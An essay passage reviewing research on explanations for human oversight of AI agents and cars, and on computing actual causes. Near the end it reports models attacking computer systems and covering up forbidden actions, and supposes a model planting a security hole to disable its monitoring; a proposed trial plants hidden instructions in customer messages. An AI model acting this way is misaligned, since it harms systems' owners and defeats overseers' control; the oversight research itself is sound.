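In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared counterfactual and causal explanations with no explanation. They showed 127 people an app that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, using weight, sex, units drunk, drinking time and whether the stomach was full. Participants guessed the app's verdict for 40 drivers and saw the correct one after each guess. One group also read a counterfactual explanation (for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5), another group read a causal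 one ("John is over the limit because he drank 5 units"), and a control group saw only the verdict. Everyone then judged 40 new drivers without help.

The table gives each group's accuracy over both halves of the experiment, and its average ratings on two scales that run from 8 to 40:

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
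| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |

Half the drivers were over the limit, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Counterfactual explanations improved people's accuracy in predicting the app by 4.6 percentage points compared with showing the verdict alone. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of either other group, but it was significantly less satisfied and less trusting than the counterfactual group.

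The explanations being compared differ in content as well as form. A reader who learns that five units put a driver over the limit and three would not have knows roughly where that driver's limit is, which they couldn't work out from "because he drank 5 units" alone. It is a little surprising that the extra information didn't help more.

Whichever explanation people received, practice improved their judgements about sex and stomach fullness, which had only two values each, but not about weight, units or time. This may be a problem for people overseeing vehicles, because the most important quantities there, such as speed and distance, are continuous.

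Later experiments with a version of the same app tested decisions as well as predictions. When 177 people predicted the app's verdicts, they again found counterfactual explanations more helpful but predicted no better with them. Another 173 people imagined that the details in each case were their own, and decided whether they would be willing to drive or, in a second version, to handle a chemical. Their decisions were more accurate overall after counterfactual explanations, but when driving or handling the chemical was unsafe, they decided better after causal explanations. Since an overseer's main job is to catch the bad cases, the overall advantage may not apply to oversight.

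The same experiments included an app that always gave the wrong verdict. After seeing 16 of its verdicts about drivers, people predicted the next 16 correctly only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They seem to have relied on what they knew about alcohol instead of what the app had just done, and neither form of explanation helped. Overseers face a similar difficulty, because they need to foresee which decisions an agent will get wrong.

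Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether explanations change how people use advice. In their study, 286 people answered multiple-choice questions with suggestions from a virtual agent. Seven groups each received a different kind of explanation, such as counterfactuals, decision trees or probabilities, and an eighth received none. Explanations did not change how readily people followed the agent. People who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more and scored better, but this correlation doesn't show that explanations improved anyone's score. The researchers prepared the explanations themselves, so the study tested how people respond to well-chosen explanations, not whether a program can produce them.

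### Drivers in a car that brakes by itself

An experiment with drivers comes closer to oversight because a driver has real controls and little time. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a driving simulator for about half an hour. The students steered, but the car braked automatically for obstacles such as debris or a pedestrian. One group heard how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), one heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), one heard both and one heard neither.

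Drivers who heard only a "how" message ("Car is braking") ran off the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard a "why" message. Koo and colleagues suggest that the "how" message by itself made the car seem responsible, so drivers became passive even about steering, which was still their job. Among drivers who didn't hear the "how" message, adding the "why" message made no difference.

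The students who heard both messages drove most safely but also felt the most anxious, annoyed or frustrated. They were more accepting of the car when it gave a reason. A manufacturer that chose messages based on what customers said they liked could therefore reject the safest option.

However, the evidence for greater safety is weak. The messages had a significant effect on only one of six measures, running off the road, and not on others such as collisions and speeding. With six independent measures, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% threshold by luck is about 26%. Each group also had only 16 students. The automatic braking was there to help, so the drivers did not have to notice that the car was making a mistake and overrule it.

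### Passengers who can ask questions

A fixed message may not tell passengers what they want to know. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) first let 17 people question a "car" whose answers came from a hidden researcher. The participants watched 30-second videos of ordinary driving, near-crashes and crashes, and asked over 300 questions. About 23% concerned what the car could do and how it worked in general. Participants seldom asked "why not" or "what if" outright, although one asked whether the car could have moved into a different lane. They asked an average of three or four follow-ups to each main question.

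In a second study, 83 people watched six videos of near-crashes and crashes. Some then read an explanation, some could question a language model, some had both and some had neither. A quiz tested what they had understood about each incident:

| Group | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| Video only | 56.7 |
| Questions only | 58.3 |
| Written explanation only | 65.1 |
| Written explanation and questions | 65.1 |

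The written explanation helped, but being able to ask questions added no detectable benefit. One reason may be that people didn't know what to ask. Without the written explanation, only 42% of their questions were about the incident. The language model answered 95% of questions about incidents correctly, but only about 50–60% of the more general ones. The model was GPT-3, so a current one would probably make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't by itself lead people to ask about the right things.

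The quiz favoured the written explanation, because Molaei and colleagues based both the explanation and the correct answers on the same expert notes. The higher scores may therefore partly reflect memory of the text. The experiment shows that people can learn what happened in a traffic incident from a short account of it. Participants believed that the car in the videos was driving itself, but the videos came from a study of human drivers, so the experiment cannot show that participants learned how an autonomous car makes decisions.

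### Wrong explanations and misplaced trust

An explanation can do harm by making people distrust an agent that is working well. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people simulated journeys in three versions, with the same correct driving but different explanations. In one example, the car braked for a pedestrian. It correctly said so in the first version, wrongly said it was braking for a cyclist in the second, and in the third also wrongly said it was merging right.

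| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Confidence in its driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

The lower confidence in the driving is reasonable if the software that steers the car also produces its explanations, since calling a pedestrian a cyclist suggests faulty perception. If a separate program writes the explanations, the mistake is weak evidence of how well the car drives. Passengers usually can't tell which program wrote them. Confidence fell further when acting on the wrong description would have led to an accident. Every participant saw all three versions of each journey, which probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be on a real trip.

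Those errors were easy to spot because anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended not to notice wrong explanations and believed the system anyway. Similarly, an overseer of the support agent may find "The goods arrived damaged" a believable reason for a refund, but can't tell from that sentence whether it was the real reason.

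An explanation can also encourage over-reliance by making people feel they understand the agent. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. People who saw rules explaining why the app recommended one dose rather than another felt they understood it better, but they predicted its advice no better than people without explanations and tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Silva and colleagues mention another experiment in which people agreed with a tool more often when it gave explanations, even if it was mistaken, but their own study found no such effect.

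Explaining a program's predictions might also harm people by misleading them about real causes, a possibility Tešić and Hahn (2022) examine in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. Someone misled in this way might act on a factor that predicts an outcome without causing it, like the loan applicant who rents a safety deposit box.

Explanations also take time and attention. At 150 spoken words a minute, "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h covers about 78 metres. "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds, or 22 metres. Koo and colleagues attribute the anxiety of the drivers who heard both messages to having too much to process, but did not measure workload. Molaei and colleagues measured it and found no difference between their groups, but their participants sat at a laptop with nothing to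 control, so this result doesn't show that a driver could cope with the same amount of text.

Explaining earlier would avoid some of the delay. University of Michigan researchers found that explanations raised trust only if the car gave them before it acted, according to DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*. An early explanation also gives people time to object, which is a reason to test whether they intervene better as well as whether they trust the car more.

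### Does adding a person help?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They report differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations from the system made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

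The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better alone, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). One team of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
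| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation will help an overseer only if it makes the agent's mistakes easier to tell apart from its good decisions. An explanation that makes every decision more convincing would not help.

As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a loss again in a much larger analysis of generative AI, which covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35).

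This time, people gained more from working with AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The comparison was exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, such as the task or the kind of participant. The gain was also measured against people working alone, whereas an overseer usually aims to improve on what the agent would do alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

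Both analyses use average performance, which doesn't fully capture the purpose of oversight. An overseer who slightly slows a fleet of robots but prevents its one serious accident may be worth having, even though average performance falls. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a person with an explanation will improve on the agent alone.

### How to test it properly

Few of these experiments closely resemble an overseer's work. The participants were students and online volunteers rather than trained operators, and most of them watched videos or read short descriptions. Those who said they would take control of a car could not actually do so, and this was also true in the study by Nashed and colleagues that used clips of motorway driving.

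Results for laypeople could overstate or understate how much explanations help operators. An operator who already knows how the robot's door rule works might gain nothing from an explanation that helps a beginner. But an expert might benefit from a detail that a beginner would ignore.

A more decisive trial would give trained operators live control of simulated agents, some of which fail. The operators would need a choice of actions that suit different faults, such as telling a car that a lane is closed or stopping it. Random assignment to five groups would separate the possible reasons for any improvement:

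1. No explanation.
2. The relevant facts from the log, without any claim about causes.
3. A faithful explanation of what caused the behaviour.
4. The same explanation with a statement of which available action would change the outcome.
5. A fluent but false explanation.

If the third group did no better than the second, the benefit would come from the facts, not the causal analysis. If the fourth group did better than the third, that would support Beckers's view that explanations should guide action. The fifth group would show how easily a false explanation can persuade people to make a bad decision. Testing this would be too dangerous on a real road, but not in a simulator.

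The researchers could score each decision by rerunning the same scene without the operator's intervention. That would show whether the intervention prevented a failure, caused one or made no difference. They should also count missed failures and needless interventions separately. The following invented figures for 100 runs, ten of which would fail without help, show why:

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
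|---|---|---|
| Failures stopped, out of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Needless stops, out of 90 | 18 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 89 |

With explanations, the operators decide correctly 89% of the time instead of 78%. They make 14 fewer needless stops but miss seven failures instead of four, so the explanations are worth having only if a missed failure is less than about 4.7 times as bad as a needless stop. That may be true of a parcel robot that gets stuck, but not of a car that could hit a road worker.

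The trial would need about 350 people per group to detect a rise in correct interventions from 60% to 70% if each person made one decision (with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of finding a real effect). Few companies employ that many operators, so each would have to make many decisions. Long sessions with few failures would also show whether people keep reading the explanations when nothing has gone wrong for hours. Short experiments with many crashes are a poor test of this because they keep people unusually alert.

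Language-model agents would need a separate trial, since their overseers read text and approve actions instead of watching a road. Managers could review a support agent's proposed refunds and approve, change or block each one. Some customers' messages would contain hidden instructions. One group of managers would see the agent's own reason for the refund, another would see which part of the message had changed the decision in repeated reruns, and a third would see only the message. The trial would measure how many bad refunds went through, how many honest customers were refused and how long each case took. It should also record how much the managers liked the explanations, to test whether their ratings predict how well they used them.

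## How much formal precision does a useful explanation need?

The operators in such a trial would need explanations that are both faithful and ready in time. These aims can conflict, because a more exact explanation usually takes longer to compute and depends on a more accurate causal model. It also tends to contain more detail, which takes time to read.

### How hard it is to find an actual cause

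How hard it is to decide whether something is an actual cause depends on the version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues determined the computational complexity for the 2005 version and summarised Eiter and Lukasiewicz's findings for the 2001 version. Halpern determined it for the 2015 version.

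| Version | Is this one variable a cause? | Is this set of variables a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete if every variable has only two values, otherwise Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | The question doesn't arise, because every cause is a single variable |
| 2005 | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete | D<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D<sub>1</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete |

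Under the 2015 version, a proposed witness is easy to check. To test the effect of removing the person while keeping the door rule silent, a program only has to solve the corridor equations once. Problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly make up the class NP. The hardest of these are called NP-complete, and no known method solves them quickly in every case. If the proposed cause is a set of variables, the program must also establish that no smaller part of the set would suffice, which puts the problem in D<sub>1</sub><sup>P</sup>. The 2005 version is harder still, because checking even one proposed witness can mean testing every subset of the variables in it.

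In a search for causes, each variable apart from the outcome can be part of the suspected cause, stay fixed at its actual value or follow its equation. With n such yes-or-no variables, there are therefore 3<sup>n</sup> combinations. The corridor model has four of these variables and so 81 combinations, but 20 variables give about 3.5 billion and 28 give about 23 trillion. At a million combinations a second, a computer would need about an hour to test them all for 20 variables and almost nine months for 28.

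The results in the table are for the worst case, so a method can still be quick on many of the models engineers use.

### Keeping only the most promising changes

Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, look for causes under the 2015 version without trying every combination. Their basic method works as follows:

1. Change each variable separately and see whether the outcome still occurs.
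2. Keep the few changes that seem closest to preventing the outcome, and drop the rest.
3. Extend each of these by changing one more variable or by holding one more at its actual value.
4. If a combination prevents the outcome, record the changed variables as a cause and ignore larger sets that contain them. Then return to step 2 with the remaining combinations.

The user adjusts the precision by choosing how many changes to keep and how many rounds to run, and also has to supply a score for how close a change comes to preventing the outcome. For a simulated flock that had collided with an obstacle, the score was each agent's distance from the obstacle's centre. There is no general method for finding a good score.

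The corridor shows what can go wrong. Suppose the program prefers changes that leave fewer variables with the value 1, which is the score Reyd and colleagues used in their main experiments. Removing the person and opening the door then tie for first place, followed by silencing the guard. If the program keeps only one change and the tie goes to the door, every later combination includes the open door:

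| Changes kept in each round | Causes reported |
|---|---|
| 1 | Person and door together; guard and door together |
| 2 | Person; guard and door together |
| 3 | Person; guard |

Only the last row is correct. The narrower searches find ways to prevent the halt, but they wrongly identify the door as part of a cause.

Reyd and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on 300 small random models with 5 to 10 variables:

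| Search | Models with exactly the right causes | Median number of model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 1,342 |
| At most five rounds | 95% | 935 |
| At most three rounds | 76% | 250 |
| Four changes kept | 59% | 148 |
| At most two rounds | 56% | 70 |

Two rounds take about a twentieth of the work, but the result is wrong for nearly half the models.

If the user knows which variables affect which, a second method can work backwards from the outcome, searching first the variables that directly affect it and then the variables that affect those. Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact form of this method finds every cause. On a 113-variable model of ten attackers trying to steal a computer's master key, an approximate form found every cause in an average of 1.2 seconds. That model suits the method well because each cause involves only one or two attackers.

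For systems that behave partly at random, as language-model agents do, the program has to repeat each test. Concentrating the repeats on borderline cases reduced the number of evaluations by up to 37%.

### Averaging over witnesses

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, replace the search for a witness with an average. To illustrate the problem, they describe a bank that checks men's credit and rejects everyone else outright. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. By the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit was a cause, since changing only one of them would still have led to a rejection. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, tends to divide responsibility about equally between the two.

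The 2015 version gives the intuitive answer. Alice never failed a credit check, because the bank didn't run one. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause. Changing her credit makes no difference.

In the 2015 version, the test is whether any witness reveals such a difference. Urbaniak and colleagues measure how often a difference appears across randomly selected witnesses, and combine this with a measure of whether the factor was sufficient for the outcome. In a simplified calculation for the corridor, a program removes the person and either holds each of the other three variables (the door, the guard and the door rule) fixed or leaves it free, which gives eight possible witnesses. The robot drives on in two of them, so the person scores 0.25. The guard scores 0.5 and the door 0.

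A program can estimate such averages from a sample. Ten random witnesses would miss the person's effect about 6% of the time. But if a robot has ten backup rules and the program has to hold all ten inactive to reveal a cause, only one witness in 1,024 does so, and a sample of 1,000 would miss the cause 38% of the time. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case takes no less computation than before. The analyst can, however, choose how much computation to use.

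In tests on a small artificial model, the scores agreed with the actual-causation verdicts on all ten checks. Sampling also kept giving correct answers on problems too large for exact enumeration, with an hour of computing on inexpensive hardware. The method needs a causal model that includes probabilities, which may be harder to obtain than the computing time.

### Exact causes of a neural network's decision

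In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) give exact answers, but only for neural networks whose inputs are all yes-or-no variables. The user must also supply equations for how the inputs affect one another.

Their program saves time by ruling out many witnesses at once. In one example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or above as high risk. To test whether the applicant's high income is a cause, the program first leaves the witness open and calculates that the changed score must lie between 0.08 and 1. This range is inconclusive, so the program divides the possible witnesses into four smaller groups. For each group, the whole range lies above 0.5. No witness can therefore change the decision, so high income is not a cause by itself.

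With 20 variables, the median time was 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for trying every combination. With 28 variables, the median rose to 34.5 seconds. Strobel and colleagues stopped each run after three minutes, and by 34 variables no run finished in time.

They also tested the search by Reyd and colleagues, which was the fastest method for up to 10 variables but never finished with 16 or more. This seems at odds with its success on 113 variables. A likely reason is that a neural network takes all its inputs directly, so working backwards from the outcome does not break the problem into smaller parts.

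Limiting the search to causes of at most eight variables made larger problems feasible, and almost all runs with up to 38 variables finished. But that limit would have excluded about 40% of the causes that the unlimited search found. An auditor who needs a complete list of causes would have to use smaller models.

### When the model is wrong

No search can correct a mistake in the causal model. Suppose an engineer writes down the corridor model but leaves out the door rule, R, because the log shows that it didn't fire. The equation for halting becomes H = G or D: the robot halts if the guard fires or the door is closed. This shorter model predicts correctly whether the robot halts in all four contexts, yet the verdict under the 2015 version changes:

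| Suspect | Full model | Model without the door rule |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | A cause | Not a cause |
| Closed door | Not part of any cause | Part of a cause, together with the person |

An exact algorithm would report the wrong verdict every time. The mistake would not show up in ordinary logs, but the engineer could detect it by disabling the door rule, clearing the path and leaving the door closed. The real robot would then keep driving, whereas the shorter model predicts that it would stop.

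Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that the 2005 version has the same weakness. Under that version, Billy's throw counts as a cause of the bottle shattering unless the model includes variables for whose rock hit the bottle.

Reyd and colleagues measured how errors in the causal graph affect their backwards search. They kept the equations correct but added or removed arrows showing which variables affect which:

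| Graph given to the exact backwards search | Models with exactly the right causes | Median number of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 938 |
| One false arrow added per variable | 100% | 1,256 |
| Two false arrows added per variable | 100% | 2,342 |
| Up to one true arrow removed per variable | 40% | 256 |
| Up to two true arrows removed per variable | 14% | 58 |

An engineer who is unsure whether one variable affects another should include the arrow, because a missing arrow hides a cause, while an unnecessary one only takes extra time.

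The basic search needs no graph. On the same 300 models, a rough version that kept only four changes in each round got 59% exactly right. The exact search, using a graph with missing arrows, got 40% right and used more evaluations. Both still needed a reliable way to find out what each change would do.

Ignoring how inputs affect one another also adds false causes. Strobel and colleagues examined a network trained on data from the US food-assistance programme SNAP to flag households whose benefits might contain errors. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median number of causes per flagged household rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to their causal model. In their artificial tests, assuming independence recovered only a third of the true causes. These figures measure departures from the researchers' causal model, which may itself be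 wrong.

### Describing the agent more coarsely

Leaving out the door rule was a mistake, but a simpler model can be sound. Causal abstraction replaces a detailed causal model with a coarser one in which one variable may stand for several. In the corridor, "obstacle" (O) could stand for a person or a closed door, and "safety routine" (S) for the guard or the door rule. The coarse model then has two equations, S = O and H = S.

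The coarse model is a sound abstraction if two procedures always agree. One is to intervene in the detailed model and then translate the result into coarse terms. The other is to make the matching intervention in the coarse model. In symbols:

τ(M<sub>i</sub>) = M\*<sub>ω(i)</sub>

Here M<sub>i</sub> is the result of intervention i in the detailed model, τ translates that result into coarse terms, ω(i) is the matching coarse intervention, and M\* is the coarse model. The condition has to hold in every context, and for every intervention that the coarse model is supposed to cover:

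| Intervention in the detailed model | What the robot does | Matching coarse intervention | What the coarse model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable both routines | Drives on | S = 0 | Drives on |
| Clear the path and open the door | Drives on | O = 0 | Drives on |
| Disable only the guard, with a person in the path | Halts if the door is closed, otherwise drives on | None | No prediction |

Disabling only the guard has no counterpart in the coarse model, because the effect depends on the door and the coarse model records only that there is some obstacle. If an engineer described that repair as "turning off the safety routine", the coarse model would wrongly predict that the robot always drives on.

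Within its limits, the coarse model makes the halt easier to explain. The obstacle is a but-for cause, so the explanation doesn't require resolving preemption or finding a witness. An operator can be told, "There are obstacles ahead, and the robot will move when all of them are gone." This is true, quick to work out and what the operator needs to know. The word "all" is essential because an operator who thought the person was the only obstacle would leave the door closed.

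A coarse variable can be enough to explain one outcome but not another. Suppose the guard brakes so hard that a parcel falls off, while the door rule stops the robot gently. "A safety routine fired" is enough to explain the halt, but it doesn't explain the fallen parcel. To explain why the parcel fell, an investigator has to treat the two routines separately again.

Researchers can use the same test on a neural network, which may contain billions of internal values. Suppose they suspect one group of these values represents whether the door is closed. They can record the group's values when the door is open, insert them while the network receives an image of a closed door, and see whether the robot drives on. If the robot behaves as the coarse model predicts across many scenes, they have good evidence that "door closed" is a faithful description of those values, and they don't need to explain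 what each value does separately. If the prediction is right in only nine scenes out of ten, the description may still be useful, but an explanation based on it will sometimes be wrong.

### Too many causes to read

Even a correct model can produce more causes than people will read. The SNAP network's decisions to flag households had a median of 23 causes each. Strobel and colleagues argue that auditors and engineers need all of them, because reporting only one can hide other, independent reasons for the decision. But a caseworker with dozens of files to review is unlikely to study 23 causes in each. In the StarCraft experiment, a more detailed causal graph did not help people predict the agent's behaviour better.

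Reyd and colleagues accept that their output is not yet an explanation for users, and that a later step has to select what is relevant. Their results also suggest keeping that selection separate from the search for causes. In their tests, steering the search towards causes that disturb the rest of the system as little as possible made it worse at finding causes at all, even though such causes may make better explanations.

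However, selection can introduce a new error if it drops the witness. A caseworker who sees only "negative cash flow" may think correcting it would have changed the decision, even if other inputs would also have changed and cancelled the effect.

### Where errors are expensive

Formal precision is most justified when a wrong cause would mean blaming the wrong person or part. In the example of Alice and the bank, a method that assigned half the responsibility to her credit would give the bank an undeserved defence. A court can also wait weeks for an analysis. Exact definitions do not settle every question of blame, but they force each side to state which facts it is holding fixed, so the other side can challenge them.

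Urbaniak and colleagues point out that an exact verdict on causation can still be too coarse for assigning blame. In their example, someone drops a lit match beside a petrol pump and causes a fire. In another version, the person is far from the pump, but the match sets light to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the petrol station. The match is an actual cause of the fire in both versions. Weighting witnesses (the counterfactual scenarios used to establish causation) by how ordinary they are can give the second person a lower score, but someone has to choose and defend the weights.

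A certifier may need to know that no single sensor failure can stop a robot from braking, and a random sample that contains no such failure doesn't prove that there is none. Strobel and colleagues' method discards a group of witnesses only after proving that none of them works, so it can support the claim that no such failure exists, at least in the model. Engineers making repairs also need exact answers, because if they're given the wrong cause, they will look in the wrong routine.

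Rough answers are most useful to someone who has to act immediately. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 80 metres in the 5.8 seconds that the exact method takes with 20 variables, and a real traffic scene has far more than 20. A remote operator who learns within a second that the car has probably missed a lane closure can stop it and leave engineers to work out why. If stopping is safe and easy to reverse, a wrong guess does little harm. A detailed model that takes months to build may also be of little use if the agent's software has changed by the time the model is ready.

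A rough answer should be clearly marked as rough. "Probably missed a closure" prompts the operator to check the camera, whereas an equally uncertain message worded as a definite diagnosis doesn't.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

AI companies face a similar choice when they study their own models. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

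Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and translating its internal activity into text has been more practical. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, though Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

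Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving problems that matter for safety. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as asking the model questions or reading its reasoning, and designing new methods only if those fail.

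These decisions support the view that people can use partial explanations before anyone has a full one, but they are weaker evidence that precision is unnecessary. Another of Anthropic's reasons is a growing need to find the root causes of particular incidents, including cases in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the situation drove its decision. These are questions about the actual cause of a single event, and a vague answer could lead to the wrong response. If a model puts a security hole into a monitoring program, for example, its developers need to know whether it was confused or meant to disable the monitoring, because they would respond very differently in each case.

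The team has therefore given up completeness for now. An investigator can still try to be precise about why a model did one thing, even without being able to explain everything else it does.

### Different questions or a real trade-off?

Some apparent conflicts between precision and usefulness come from answering the wrong question. In the corridor, the actual cause is the person alone, but acting on that answer would not get the robot moving. The narrowest search gave "person and door together", which is inaccurate as the actual cause but is exactly what has to change to free the robot. This answer is useful because it correctly answers the operator's question, so the example does not show that operators are better off with inaccurate explanations.

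The operator's question also takes less computation to answer. Without witnesses, each variable is either changed or left alone, so n variables have 2<sup>n</sup> combinations instead of 3<sup>n</sup>. With 28 variables, that is about 268 million combinations instead of 23 trillion. At a million combinations a second, checking them all would take four and a half minutes instead of almost nine months. Leaving out variables that the operator can't change would reduce the number further.

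This suggests a practical limit on precision, which is that an explanation needs only the distinctions that would change what its recipient does. Which routine fired matters to the engineer but not to the operator. The limit is harder to apply to a log or an accident report, because nobody knows in advance who will read it or what they will want to do. It is safer to record the detailed facts in these documents and produce simpler explanations from them later.

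Precision and speed still conflict when one person needs an exact answer and can't wait for it. Engineers can avoid this in small systems by computing the answers in advance. The corridor has only four contexts, so the robot could store an explanation for each. But twenty independent yes-or-no factors would give about a million contexts, and a car on a public road will meet situations that nobody listed. Its remote operator may have to act on a provisional explanation that the engineers later correct.
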